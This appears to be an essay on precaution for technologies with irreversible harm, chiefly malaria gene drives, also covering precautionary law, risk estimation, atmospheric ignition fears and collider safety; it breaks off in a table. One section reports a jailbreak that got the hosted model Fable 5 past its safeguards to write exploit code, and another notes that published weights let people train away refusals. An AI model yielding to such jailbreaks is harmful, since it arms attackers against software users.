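# Precaution, hubris and fear in decisions about technologies whose harm cannot be undone

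## The question and the two mistakes at stake

A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to nearly all of its offspring, instead of the usual half or so. It therefore spreads through a wild population without further human help. Researchers at the Uganda Virus Research Institute are working towards a gene drive for the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and at some point a government will have to decide whether to release one. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what a society should do with this kind of technology, which may bring great good but could also do harm that nobody can undo. The best-known answers are called the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm.

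### A mosquito that nobody can recall

In News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, Federica Bernardini of Imperial College London describes how the drive works. Modified males mate with wild females. Females that carry the change cannot produce eggs. This would normally eliminate the change within a few generations, but the drive passes it to almost every offspring. Each generation has fewer fertile females than the last, until the population collapses. So far this has happened only in cages. Target Malaria, the non-profit consortium behind the research, controlled mosquito populations for a year in large cages built to resemble natural surroundings. In December 2025 it published results on a second design, which also skews births towards males and which eliminated caged populations.

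Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito anywhere. Target Malaria hopes to run field trials by 2030, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*, and the Ugandan team still works indoors with modified mosquitoes that carry no drive. Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* shows why the work is going slowly: the altered genes cannot be withdrawn after a release, and they may well cross borders.

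A government can make two mistakes here. One is to allow the release of a technology that turns out to do grave harm. Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for a coalition that monitors biotechnology in Burkina Faso, fears that reducing the number of mosquitoes could have environmental consequences that no one can predict. Bernardini answers that studies suggest the target species are not keystone species in any food chain and that other insects may fill their place. She works on the project, so she speaks from the developer's side, though that doesn't make her wrong.

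The opposite error, mistaken restraint, is holding back a technology that would have done more good than harm. Jimmy Opigo, who manages the malaria programme at Uganda's health ministry, puts the country's malaria deaths at 16 a day, or about 5,800 a year. If a gene drive would have prevented half of those deaths, and officials held it back for five years without good reason, about 14,600 people would have died because of the delay. The half is an invented figure, because no one knows how a drive would perform outside a cage, but the calculation illustrates the scale of the possible loss. The World Health Organization put worldwide malaria deaths in 2024 at 610,000.

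In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government suspended Target Malaria's work and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. It may never become clear whether this was prudence or mistaken restraint, because the effects of a gene drive there can't be observed unless one is released.

One of the two mistakes can also be easier to foresee than the other. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of hazards from 1896 to 2000, reports that the burdens of preventive action are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign to someone, while the harms of failing to act are vague, scattered and late. That difference would push officials towards release, which is easy to believe for asbestos, where a factory owner could count his lost sales. With a gene drive against malaria, it could push them towards delay, because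 a failure would be traced to a named product and its manufacturer, while a child's death from malaria during the delay would resemble earlier deaths in the same village and prompt no inquiry.

### Three positions

One answer is to demand a stricter test before release wherever the harm would be irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo it, or only at a cost or delay out of proportion to the original act. Ordinary regulation often lets a product out, watches for damage and then corrects it. This works only if correction is possible. Where it isn't, proof of harm comes too late to be of much use, so the product has to be examined first. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) argue in *The Precautionary Principle* that if people always wait for scientific certainty, others may die in the meantime and the damage to nature may be permanent. Their model is drug regulation, which requires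 a drug maker to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Precautionary governance extends that requirement by using law and institutions to make developers meet a safety standard before release, and the standard rises with the severity and duration of the possible harm.

The hubris argument concerns the people who decide. On this view, we should hold back, whatever the estimated risk, because we overrate our understanding or our control. The Belgian jurist Herman Cousy (1996), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reports at length one version from the French scholar François Ewald. Ewald held that societies once knew enough to master the dangers they could create, but that what we can do (*le pouvoir*) has now outgrown what we know (*le savoir*). Lecture slides from CCCEP (2015), a British centre for climate economics, treat the European Environment Agency's case histories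 as a warning against "misplaced certainty" about safety. The agency asks for science with "more humility and less hubris", but mainly as a way to improve appraisal by including more kinds of evidence and involving more people. It adds that over-precaution also does harm, through lost innovations and abandoned lines of research. The German philosopher Hans Jonas went much further and wanted gloomy forecasts to weigh more than hopeful ones.

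Others reject both views and argue that fear misleads as badly as overconfidence. In *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction*, the writer Tomas Pueyo claims that people could already eradicate malaria if they wanted to, and calls the main reason they don't "crazy". The evidence comes from cages, so it doesn't establish that they could do so already. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* credits a more careful version of the complaint to the bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm. If a regulator systematically gives evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety, its beliefs become less accurate, and decisions based on them may do more harm than good. People who hold this view can accept that technologies are sometimes harmful while thinking that a frightened forecaster deserves as much suspicion as a confident one, and that fear also harms people.

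The stricter-test argument and the hubris argument are independent, though they are easy to confuse because both end in "wait". If a committee puts the chance of grave ecological harm from a gene drive at 1 in 1,000, someone who wants a stricter test can accept that number. She asks how large the harm from the technology would be and whether anyone could repair it, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad season may be acceptable where the same chance of a permanent loss is not. Someone moved by the hubris argument asks how the committee arrived at its number, and how often similar figures from similar people have turned out to be far too low. He would ask this even about a sterile insect that dies out by itself within a season.

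Distrusting experts and treating irreversible harm as a special case are separate views, though many advocates of precaution hold both. A society whose experts judged the limits of their knowledge perfectly would still have a reason to treat irreversible harm differently. A society could also distrust its experts thoroughly and see nothing special about irreversibility.

### From German law to Rio and Wingspread

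The idea entered law in West Germany as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of care or provision in advance. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), the editors of the British collection *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, follow their contributor Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen in tracing its roots further back, to a notion of good household management from "the heyday of democratic socialism in the 1930s". That is an odd description, since Hitler ruled Germany for most of that decade. Cousy traces the idea through documents starting in 1971, when the federal government drew up its first environmental programme and made Vorsorge one of its fundamental principles. It then meant little more than prevention. In a 1976 report, the government went further and held that environmental policy should not only avert imminent dangers and repair damage but also protect the foundations of nature and use them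 sparingly.

German lawyers then defined the extra step. *Gefahrenabwehr*, the averting of danger, applies when damage is probable. Vorsorge applies earlier, when there is only a suspicion of danger. Some of these lawyers also applied Vorsorge to remote and improbable accidents. Cousy objects that a small probability that one can calculate is still a matter for ordinary prevention, and that precaution begins where people do not know.

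The German principle also changes the burden of proof. According to *Precautionary principle*, published by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, the state can act before it is convinced that a risk is real, but it needs plausible or serious indications. Once it has them, whoever causes the suspected risk must refute them. The response must be proportionate, and can range from collecting information to an outright ban. The Federal Immission Control Act turns the principle into a direct duty for operators of plants that need a permit, who must take precautions against harmful effects on the environment.

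The idea moved from Germany into international texts. Ministers used it in a declaration on the North Sea in 1987, and governments adopted it as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment when the threatened damage is "serious or irreversible". Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a bolder text, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this text, "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causal links,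 and the activity's proponent, "rather than the public", bears the burden of proof.

| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| What follows | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Precautionary measures should follow |
| Limit on cost | Cost-effective measures only, within each state's capabilities | None in the wording |
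| Burden of proof | No mention | On the proponent of the activity |
| Procedure | No mention | Open and democratic, with a look at all alternatives, including no action |

Rio and Wingspread differ in strength more than their similar vocabulary suggests. Under Rio, a government may not postpone protection merely because the science is unsettled, but it may still do so because the measure costs too much. Wingspread creates a duty to act and omits Rio's words "serious or irreversible", so, read literally, it applies even to modest, repairable harm. For anyone who thinks irreversibility justifies the stricter test, Rio's wording fits that argument, while Wingspread's goes well beyond it.

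Rio does not change the burden of proof, which in most legal systems falls on those who want the protective measure. Under the German rule, the objector must first give plausible indications of harm, and the burden then shifts to the developer. Wingspread places it on the developer from the start. In the mosquito case, Rio would prevent Uganda's regulators from dismissing Tapsoba's worry simply because he cannot prove it, but they could still approve the release. Under Wingspread, Target Malaria would have to provide the evidence.

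Deciding who carries the burden of proof leaves open how much they must prove, and Wingspread's own organisers gave two answers in the same year. The Science and Environmental Health Network's conference page requires those responsible for an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness". The fact sheet that Raffensperger and colleagues circulated requires them to show that the technology is "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative exists. A gene drive against malaria might conceivably pass the second test on the ground of necessity, but no one could ever vouch that it was harmless.

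The Wingspread text also has a less obvious asymmetry, which is that it puts the burden of proof on people who propose a change but not on anyone who would leave an existing harm in place. Its duty applies to "an activity" with a proponent. Malaria threatens human health, but it is nobody's activity and has no proponent whom a regulator could call to answer for it. Supporters of a change can still appeal to the requirement to examine all the alternatives, "including no action", because an honest examination of no action would have to count the deaths from malaria.

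### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

All these wordings speak loosely of a lack of certainty, which covers three different conditions. The economist Frank Knight drew the main distinction in 1921. Under risk, a decider knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, she knows the outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. Ignorance is worse, since she does not even know all the outcomes. The European Environment Agency gives a historical example of each:

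- **Risk:** asbestos since 1965, with its known diseases and known odds.
- **Uncertainty:** antibiotics in animal feed since 1969, where scientists knew that resistance might reach human patients but not how likely that was.
- **Ignorance:** chlorofluorocarbons, the coolant and spray-can gases, before 1974, when the damage to the ozone layer had yet to occur to anyone.

A hazard can move from one condition to another. For example, the agency classifies mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as a case of ignorance until 1959 and a case of risk from 1965.

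Under risk, a decision-maker can calculate the expected harm, and an insurer can sell a policy. Under uncertainty, the probabilities needed for that calculation are missing, and philosophers disagree about what should replace them. Ignorance can be described accurately only afterwards. A chemist in 1970, for example, could not have listed the ozone layer among the things he had failed to consider. In cases of ignorance, the agency advises looking at properties instead of effects. A substance that persists for decades or builds up in living tissue gives any unforeseen effect a long time to do harm, so persistence can serve as a warning sign before anyone knows what the harm might be. The capacity to spread without help looks like a property of the same kind.

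The gene drive falls under at least two of these headings. People can name some possible outcomes, such as the drive crossing a border or another insect taking the place of the vanished mosquito, but they cannot put reliable odds on them. There might also be outcomes nobody has thought of. A regulator makes the overconfident mistake by treating the whole matter as risk and giving it a single percentage, and the fearful mistake by treating the word "unknown" as proof of danger.

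### The order of the decision

The questions are best taken in an order where each answer narrows the next. The first is whether anyone can undo the harm, because if a recall would work, most of the case for a stricter test disappears. The second is how likely the harm is, given that it has never happened. Once there is an estimate, or an admission that none is possible, the third question is whether hubris is a reason to correct the estimate or a separate reason to refrain. The fourth is which rule to use for choosing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution forbids every option, including inaction. If the rule allows delay, the last question is how much waiting is worth. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought it was often worth little, because societies become safer by trying things and correcting them.

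The decider can then test the reasoning against past cases, which show how often cautious and confident people were right. The next step is to set what proof the developer must provide, and at which stage. The last question is who should decide, which is hard to settle for the mosquito. Ifedayo Adetifa, who formerly headed Nigeria's disease-control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves and keep the final decision, but those countries may decide differently. Burkina Faso has ended the project within its borders, while Target Malaria is studying insects and talking to policymakers in neighboring Ghana.

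## Testing whether the harm could be undone

The word "irreversible" is less useful than it seems for a government deciding about the mosquito. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs only one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can't get the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it doesn't call for a precautionary principle. A regulator who objects to a technology merely because some of its effects are permanent hasn't yet given a reason to refuse it, since refusing it also has permanent effects.

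### Two things people mean by "irreversible"

Sunstein finds two more useful ideas behind the word "irreversible". One, from economics, is the loss of flexibility. A firm can't recover money spent on advertising, but it can sell a bond and get most of its money back, so a firm unsure of the future has some reason to prefer the bond. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so emitting them now takes choices away from later governments. On this view it is worth paying something to keep those choices open, and economists call the value of doing so option value.

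The other idea comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something unique. An artificial watercourse might carry as much water as a wild river, but people who value the river's origins and history would not accept it as a replacement. Sunstein adds that this doesn't make the river infinitely valuable, because people trade such goods against others all the time. On this view, no payment could make up for the loss of a species, but that doesn't determine how much to spend on protection.

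The same harm can be reversible under one of the two ideas and irreversible under the other. Suppose a second release could stop a gene drive and let the mosquitoes breed again, but left engineered DNA in all of them. The government would regain most of its flexibility, but anyone who valued the wild mosquito as it was would have lost it permanently. Few people will miss the unmodified malaria mosquito, so in this case flexibility probably matters more.

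Sunstein also treats reversibility as more a matter of cost than a yes-or-no question. People can restore a lost forest at great expense, but they cannot bring back 200 people killed by air pollution. Permanence makes a serious harm worse, but it does not make a trivial harm serious. For example, a tiny, harmless change in global temperature would not justify expensive precautions even if it lasted forever.

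### Six questions to ask before a release

A decider needs questions that she can at least try to answer in advance.

1. **Does it copy itself?** If it does, a small release can become a large problem. Take an organism that starts at 100 and doubles every week, and a team that can destroy 10,000 a week. The team can still win in week six, when there are 6,400, and has lost by week eight, when there are 25,600.
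2. **Can anyone find every copy?** One overlooked copy of a thing that multiplies can start the whole process again.
3. **Does the harm show before the thing has spread?** A recall that nobody thinks of ordering until year ten is worth little.
4. **Who can stop it, and would they?** Sunstein cites Stephen Breyer, then an appeals-court judge, who wrote in 1989 of an instinct among officials not to tear down projects once they are built.
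5. **What would reversal cost?** The answer has to include any harm that the reversal itself does.
6. **Does anything limit the damage if nobody acts?** The thing may run out of food, wear out or meet resistance.

Recalling a technology takes it out of use but does not repair the harm it has already done.

### What the questions show about six technologies

The gene drives closest to field use are "self-sustaining" and "low-threshold", to use the terms in *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes* (Abram, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026). A small release is enough to start one, and its makers intend it to persist indefinitely wherever the mosquitoes interbreed. Other designs would limit the spread in space or time, but researchers expect the self-sustaining kind to be the most cost-effective.

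Mirror-image bacteria are still hypothetical. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The fear is that immune systems and natural predators would largely fail to recognise it, though biologists still debate this.

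The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, alter it and train away its refusals. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. Readers will remember published knowledge, such as a method for making a virus spread more easily, even if the journal retracts the article.

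Aircraft could spray reflective particles, such as sulphates, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The particles would cool the planet by sending some sunlight back to space, but they would not remove greenhouse gases. They fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

| | Copies itself? | Can anyone find every copy? | Does harm show before spread? | Who can stop it? | Cost of reversal | Limits on the damage |
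|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining gene drive | Yes | No | Doubtful | Perhaps someone with a second modified mosquito | Another release, probably without a full return to the wild type | Resistance; barriers to interbreeding |
| Mirror-image bacterium | Yes, if it finds food | No | Unknown | Nobody, by any known method, once it is widespread | Unknown | Perhaps a shortage of food it can digest |
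| Published AI weights | No, but people copy them almost for free | No | Rarely | Each holder, for their own copy | No recall, only defences against misuse | Computing costs; ageing of the model |
| Published knowledge | No, but people pass it on | No | Rarely | Nobody | No recall, only control of materials | Need for skill and equipment |
| Hosted AI model | Not in ordinary use | Yes, unless the weights leak | Sometimes, through monitoring | The developer, within hours | Lost service; past outputs remain | Safeguards; the off switch |
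| Stratospheric particles | No | No need, since they fall out | Partly; weather hides regional effects | Whoever flies the aircraft | Small at first, rapid warming later | Short life of the particles |

The entry on reversing a gene drive is based on laboratory work, some of it encouraging. Chennuri, Adelman and Myles (2022) review the attempts in *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives*. In yeast, a second drive overwrote the first more than 99% of the time, but it left engineered yeast behind. In fruit flies, a genetic element built to delete and replace a drive did so efficiently, but it sometimes damaged the chromosome, and some copies of the drive survived.

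Researchers have also tested a way to stop a gene drive in the malaria mosquito itself, using insects that make a protein which blocks the drive's cutting enzyme. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* reports that this kept a caged population from collapsing, while caged populations with the drive alone collapsed after six generations. It also suggests that a reversal drive aimed only at engineered DNA would run out of targets and disappear. No one has shown that in the wild, and in 2022 Chennuri and colleagues knew of no drive that could spread efficiently and then, on command, be replaced by a fully restored wild population.

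Even a perfect genetic reversal might come too late for other species. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, a review of European rules for gene-drive insects, warns that a reversal drive may not fully repair the ecological effects of the first drive. For example, restoring a mosquito population would not bring back a predator that had died out without it.

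Some mosquitoes will carry or acquire a mutation that prevents the drive from cutting their DNA, which can slow the drive's spread. But developers have worked hard to defeat this resistance, for instance by targeting stretches of DNA that rarely vary, and their success makes the drive both more useful and harder to stop.

Early warning is also unlikely. Abram and colleagues report that the European Food Safety Authority thinks general surveillance would probably fail to catch unexpected effects of gene-drive insects, because it is hard to detect an ecological change over the relevant area, decide that it is harmful and trace it to the drive. They also note in the drive's favour that governments have for decades let people release predators and parasites against pests. These too spread by themselves, persist indefinitely and cross borders, yet most jurisdictions require no monitoring afterwards.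 This shows that a gene drive is less novel than it sounds, but not whether the drive is safe enough or the older rules are lax.

Stratospheric particles show the opposite pattern, because recalling them is easy but does the damage. Suppose a programme has run for decades and has offset 1°C of warming. At an ordinary pace of 0.2°C per decade, that warming would have taken 50 years. If the flights stopped suddenly and most of it came back within 10 to 20 years, as climate models suggest it could, the world would warm at roughly two and a half to five times the ordinary pace, and crops and wildlife would have far less time to adjust. A slow phase-out would avoid most of this, but someone would have to keep the aircraft flying through any war or depression. So a one-year trial is easy to recall safely, but a forty-year programme using the same particles may not be. The six questions therefore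 have to be asked about a release of a particular size and length.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Events have already tested whether a hosted model can be withdrawn. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards meant to keep users away from its more dangerous hacking abilities. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

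The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The newsletter aicentral reports in *Grounded* that requests to the models were failing by 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later. It gets the weekdays of the release and the order wrong, so the time it gives may also be unreliable, but nobody disputes that the recall was quick.

The recall could not undo what the model had already done. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Switching off the model did not delete that code, or anything else that users had obtained in three days.

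In this instance it probably mattered little, because all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. This was a company's test of its own product, so it is not conclusive. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that regularly publishes its models' weights. If people already have models with the same ability on their own computers, recalling a hosted model removes only one source of it.

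The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. Both the release and the government's restriction had thus been reversed within about three weeks. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests than before. On the day of the order, Anthropic had objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

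That argument is about when to use the switch, and it assumes there is one. Where both decisions are this easy to reverse, ordinary trial and error works tolerably well, though even a short recall has effects that outlast it. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the episode also affected the rival company OpenAI, which limited the release of its next model under pressure from the administration.

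### The Collingridge dilemma

Fable 5 was an easy case partly because the problem became known while its developer still had full control. David Collingridge described the more usual situation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but doesn't know what is wrong with it. By the time its faults are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1905, for example, city officials could have kept cars out of the centre by putting up a few signs, but they didn't know they might want to.

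Collingridge wanted societies to introduce new technologies in small steps and with flexible designs, rather than forbid them, so that people could learn quickly and mistakes did little harm. This is good advice for cars and power stations, but it is weaker for a self-sustaining gene drive, which may be beyond control after one small release, long before anyone depends on it.

His dilemma also makes the early ignorance sound more complete than it is. People can know without field experience that a gene drive spreads by itself, because its makers designed it to, and that a file is easy to copy. Early on, a decision-maker may be unable to predict the harm but still able to predict quite well whether a recall would work.

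A technology that is expensive to replace can still be replaced. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons even though their use in refrigerators and spray cans was entrenched. But governments could not remove the gas already released, which stayed in the air for decades.

### Losses from holding back

An opponent of precaution can apply the same test to a decision to wait, since delay can also cause harm that cannot be undone. People may die of malaria during the delay. Some researchers want to use gene drives against invasive rodents, and rats could wipe out an island bird species while officials debate whether to allow this. Knowledge can also be lost if a research team disbands, because its members have skills they never wrote down.

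Sunstein accepts all this, and writes that we are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He gives the example of American courts that were ready to halt damaging forest projects but made an exception when halting a logging road would have left diseased trees standing and let the infection spread. He adds that when a society keeps its options open, the burden may fall on the people least able to bear it. The malaria figures fit this concern, since 95% of the deaths in 2024 were in the World Health Organization's African region, according to Abram and colleagues.

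The losses from banning a technology can be compared with the losses from allowing it only if they are of a similar kind, such as lives against lives. Even then they don't necessarily cancel out, because it matters whether a later decision could stop them. A government can usually end a ban, which won't bring back the people who died because of it but will stop the losses from growing. With a self-copying technology, the losses may continue whatever the government decides later.

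Malaria kills 5,800 people a year in Uganda. If a gene drive would prevent half of those deaths, a two-year wait would result in 5,800 preventable deaths, and the delay would cause no more after that. Suppose instead that the drive fails against malaria, and that the insect which replaces the lost mosquito carries another disease that kills 500 people a year, a figure invented for the example. That toll would pass 5,800 in the twelfth year and keep rising. Both losses are deaths and cannot be undone, so a decision-maker can compare them, but she needs to know how likely each loss is and how long it would continue.

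Waiting can also cause harm that cannot be undone. If a bird species dies out while a technology that might have saved it is banned, lifting the ban later will not bring the species back. When both choices risk permanent harm, permanence does not favor either one, and the decision depends on how large and how likely each loss is. This comparison fails if one of the options could bring ruin, a loss that leaves no chance to continue.

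### Two ways to misclassify a case

The overconfident mistake is to assume that a technology can always be switched off, and gene drives have tempted people into it. Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives*, observed that predictions about reversing a drive had been optimistic while detailed analyses were missing. An official who relies on such predictions is treating the drive as if he could switch it off like a hosted AI model, when the method for stopping it has worked only in a cage. He may therefore approve a release because there is a plan to monitor it, even though he might not see trouble in time or be able to stop it.

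Fear can lead people to say, wrongly, that no release can be undone. Brazil has approved the commercial release of genetically modified mosquitoes that carry no gene drive, and Abram and colleagues report that regulators there asked only for monitoring of specific risks for a limited time. Without a drive, a gene that reduces the insects' offspring should fade from the wild population once the releases stop. An official who demands the same proof for every genetically modified mosquito as for one with a gene drive is treating a temporary change as permanent, and people may go on catching diseases that the mosquitoes could have helped to prevent.

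## Estimating the chance of a harm that has never happened

An official who wants to compare the malaria deaths from waiting with the possible harm from releasing a gene drive needs to know how likely that harm is. Insurers estimate the odds of a house fire by counting past fires, but no gene drive has been released, so any estimate has to come from an argument about how mosquitoes, genes and food chains behave. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had the same difficulty when they considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

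### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released would heat the surrounding air, which is mostly nitrogen, and the reaction might spread across the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who later ran the project's theory division, thought this very unlikely, but that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. J. Robert Oppenheimer discussed the problem with a senior colleague, Arthur Compton, and they concluded that they needed more experiments. The first bomb went off in July 1945, before anyone had made the measurements.

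A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the theoretical case in a secret report. They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to a mass of hot air with the rate at which the air would lose it. The air would lose energy mainly because fast electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and X-rays escape easily through air. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor".

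Where they lacked a number, they assumed one that made a runaway reaction more likely. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a forum post from August 2026, lists their main assumptions, which were that any two nitrogen nuclei fuse if they collide with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that every fusion releases the largest amount of energy available. Even so, the energy lost was thousands of times the energy gained at lower temperatures. The ratio fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees.

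The small margin of 1.6 applies only to air far hotter than a bomb can make it. Wiescher and Langanke write that a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. According to a calculation in the forum post, heating a large enough volume would have taken about 100 million times the energy of the 1945 bomb. The report's pessimistic assumptions provided a further margin. Later measurements suggest that the target area of nitrogen nuclei is at most half what the report assumed, which by itself would raise the worst ratio from 1.6 to about 3.2.

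The safety factor compares energies and is not a probability. To turn it into a chance of disaster, someone would have to judge how wrong the inputs might be. The "three in a million" figure often quoted with the story comes from a 1959 magazine interview with Compton, who gave it as the highest chance he would have accepted. According to the forum post, there are reasons to doubt his account.

The report's conclusion is less confident than its abstract. The abstract says that no self-propagating reaction is likely at any temperature. The last page mentions a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and recommends more work because the argument is complex and lacks a good experimental basis. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion rates, without telling the experimenters directly why the rates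 were needed.

In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe also compared the air around a bomb with the inside of a star. The centre of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees, is much hotter than that air, so nuclear reactions must be rarer around the bomb than in stars, which burn slowly for billions of years. This second argument hardly depended on the first, so a mistake in Teller's treatment of X-rays would not affect it.

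### Castle Bravo and its wrong explanation

The same laboratory made a serious error eight years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that the designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

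Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say the usual explanation is false. According to that explanation, the designers counted on lithium-6, the lighter of the two natural forms of lithium, and neglected the energy that the heavier form, lithium-7, would contribute. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, show that lithium-7 did not add very much to the yield, and colleagues at the rival Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own programs. The story was believable because knowledge of lithium-7 was poor in 1954. The estimate of one key reaction rate rose more than sixfold between March and July. Bates and Chadwick suspect other defects in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that nobody may ever fully understand the cause.

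Decision-makers can't assume that Castle Bravo's error was one forgotten item that a longer checklist would have caught. The predicted yield was too low by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, and for decades experts inside and outside the laboratory repeated the wrong explanation. If the ignition ratio of 1.6 had been a best guess, an error of that size could have eliminated the safety margin. The ratio was safer than a best guess because the calculation exaggerated the known dangers, but that gives no protection against a danger the calculation left out.

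### Adding the chance that the argument is flawed

Three researchers at Oxford turned this worry into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report has really estimated, they say, is the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

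Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster still happens is 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. The total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

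The correction matters much less when the original estimate is higher. Suppose a committee puts the chance of grave harm from a gene drive at 1 in 1,000. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that its reasoning is flawed, and a 1 in 10 chance of harm in that case, the total chance of harm is about 2 in 1,000. This is double the committee's estimate, which might change a decision, but the estimate was not wildly misleading.

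The formula applies to any unlikely catastrophe, but its test case was particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary atoms into more of itself until nothing remained of the Earth. The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, was that it might create a small black hole that would grow.

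Physicists have assessed the danger from particle colliders using theory and evidence from natural collisions. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider produces. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concludes that tiny black holes present "no conceivable danger", because these bodies have survived and because any such black hole is expected to evaporate almost at once. One influential analysis put the risk from strangelets at Brookhaven's collider below two in a billion per year of operation.

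Ord and colleagues point out that this analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the analysis reported. A mistake wouldn't mean that the Earth is in danger, but the chance of one matters more for estimating the risk than the reported figure does.

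*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a still smaller figure for the CERN machine. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. No human argument is that reliable. Someone who accepted every step of his reasoning would still have to put the chance of disaster far higher, because physicists sometimes make mistakes.

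### Where the last two numbers could come from

The answer depends heavily on two numbers that the report doesn't give. The table varies those two numbers and keeps the original estimate at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if disaster is then 1 in 10 | Total if disaster is then 1 in 1,000 | Total if disaster is then 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
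| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

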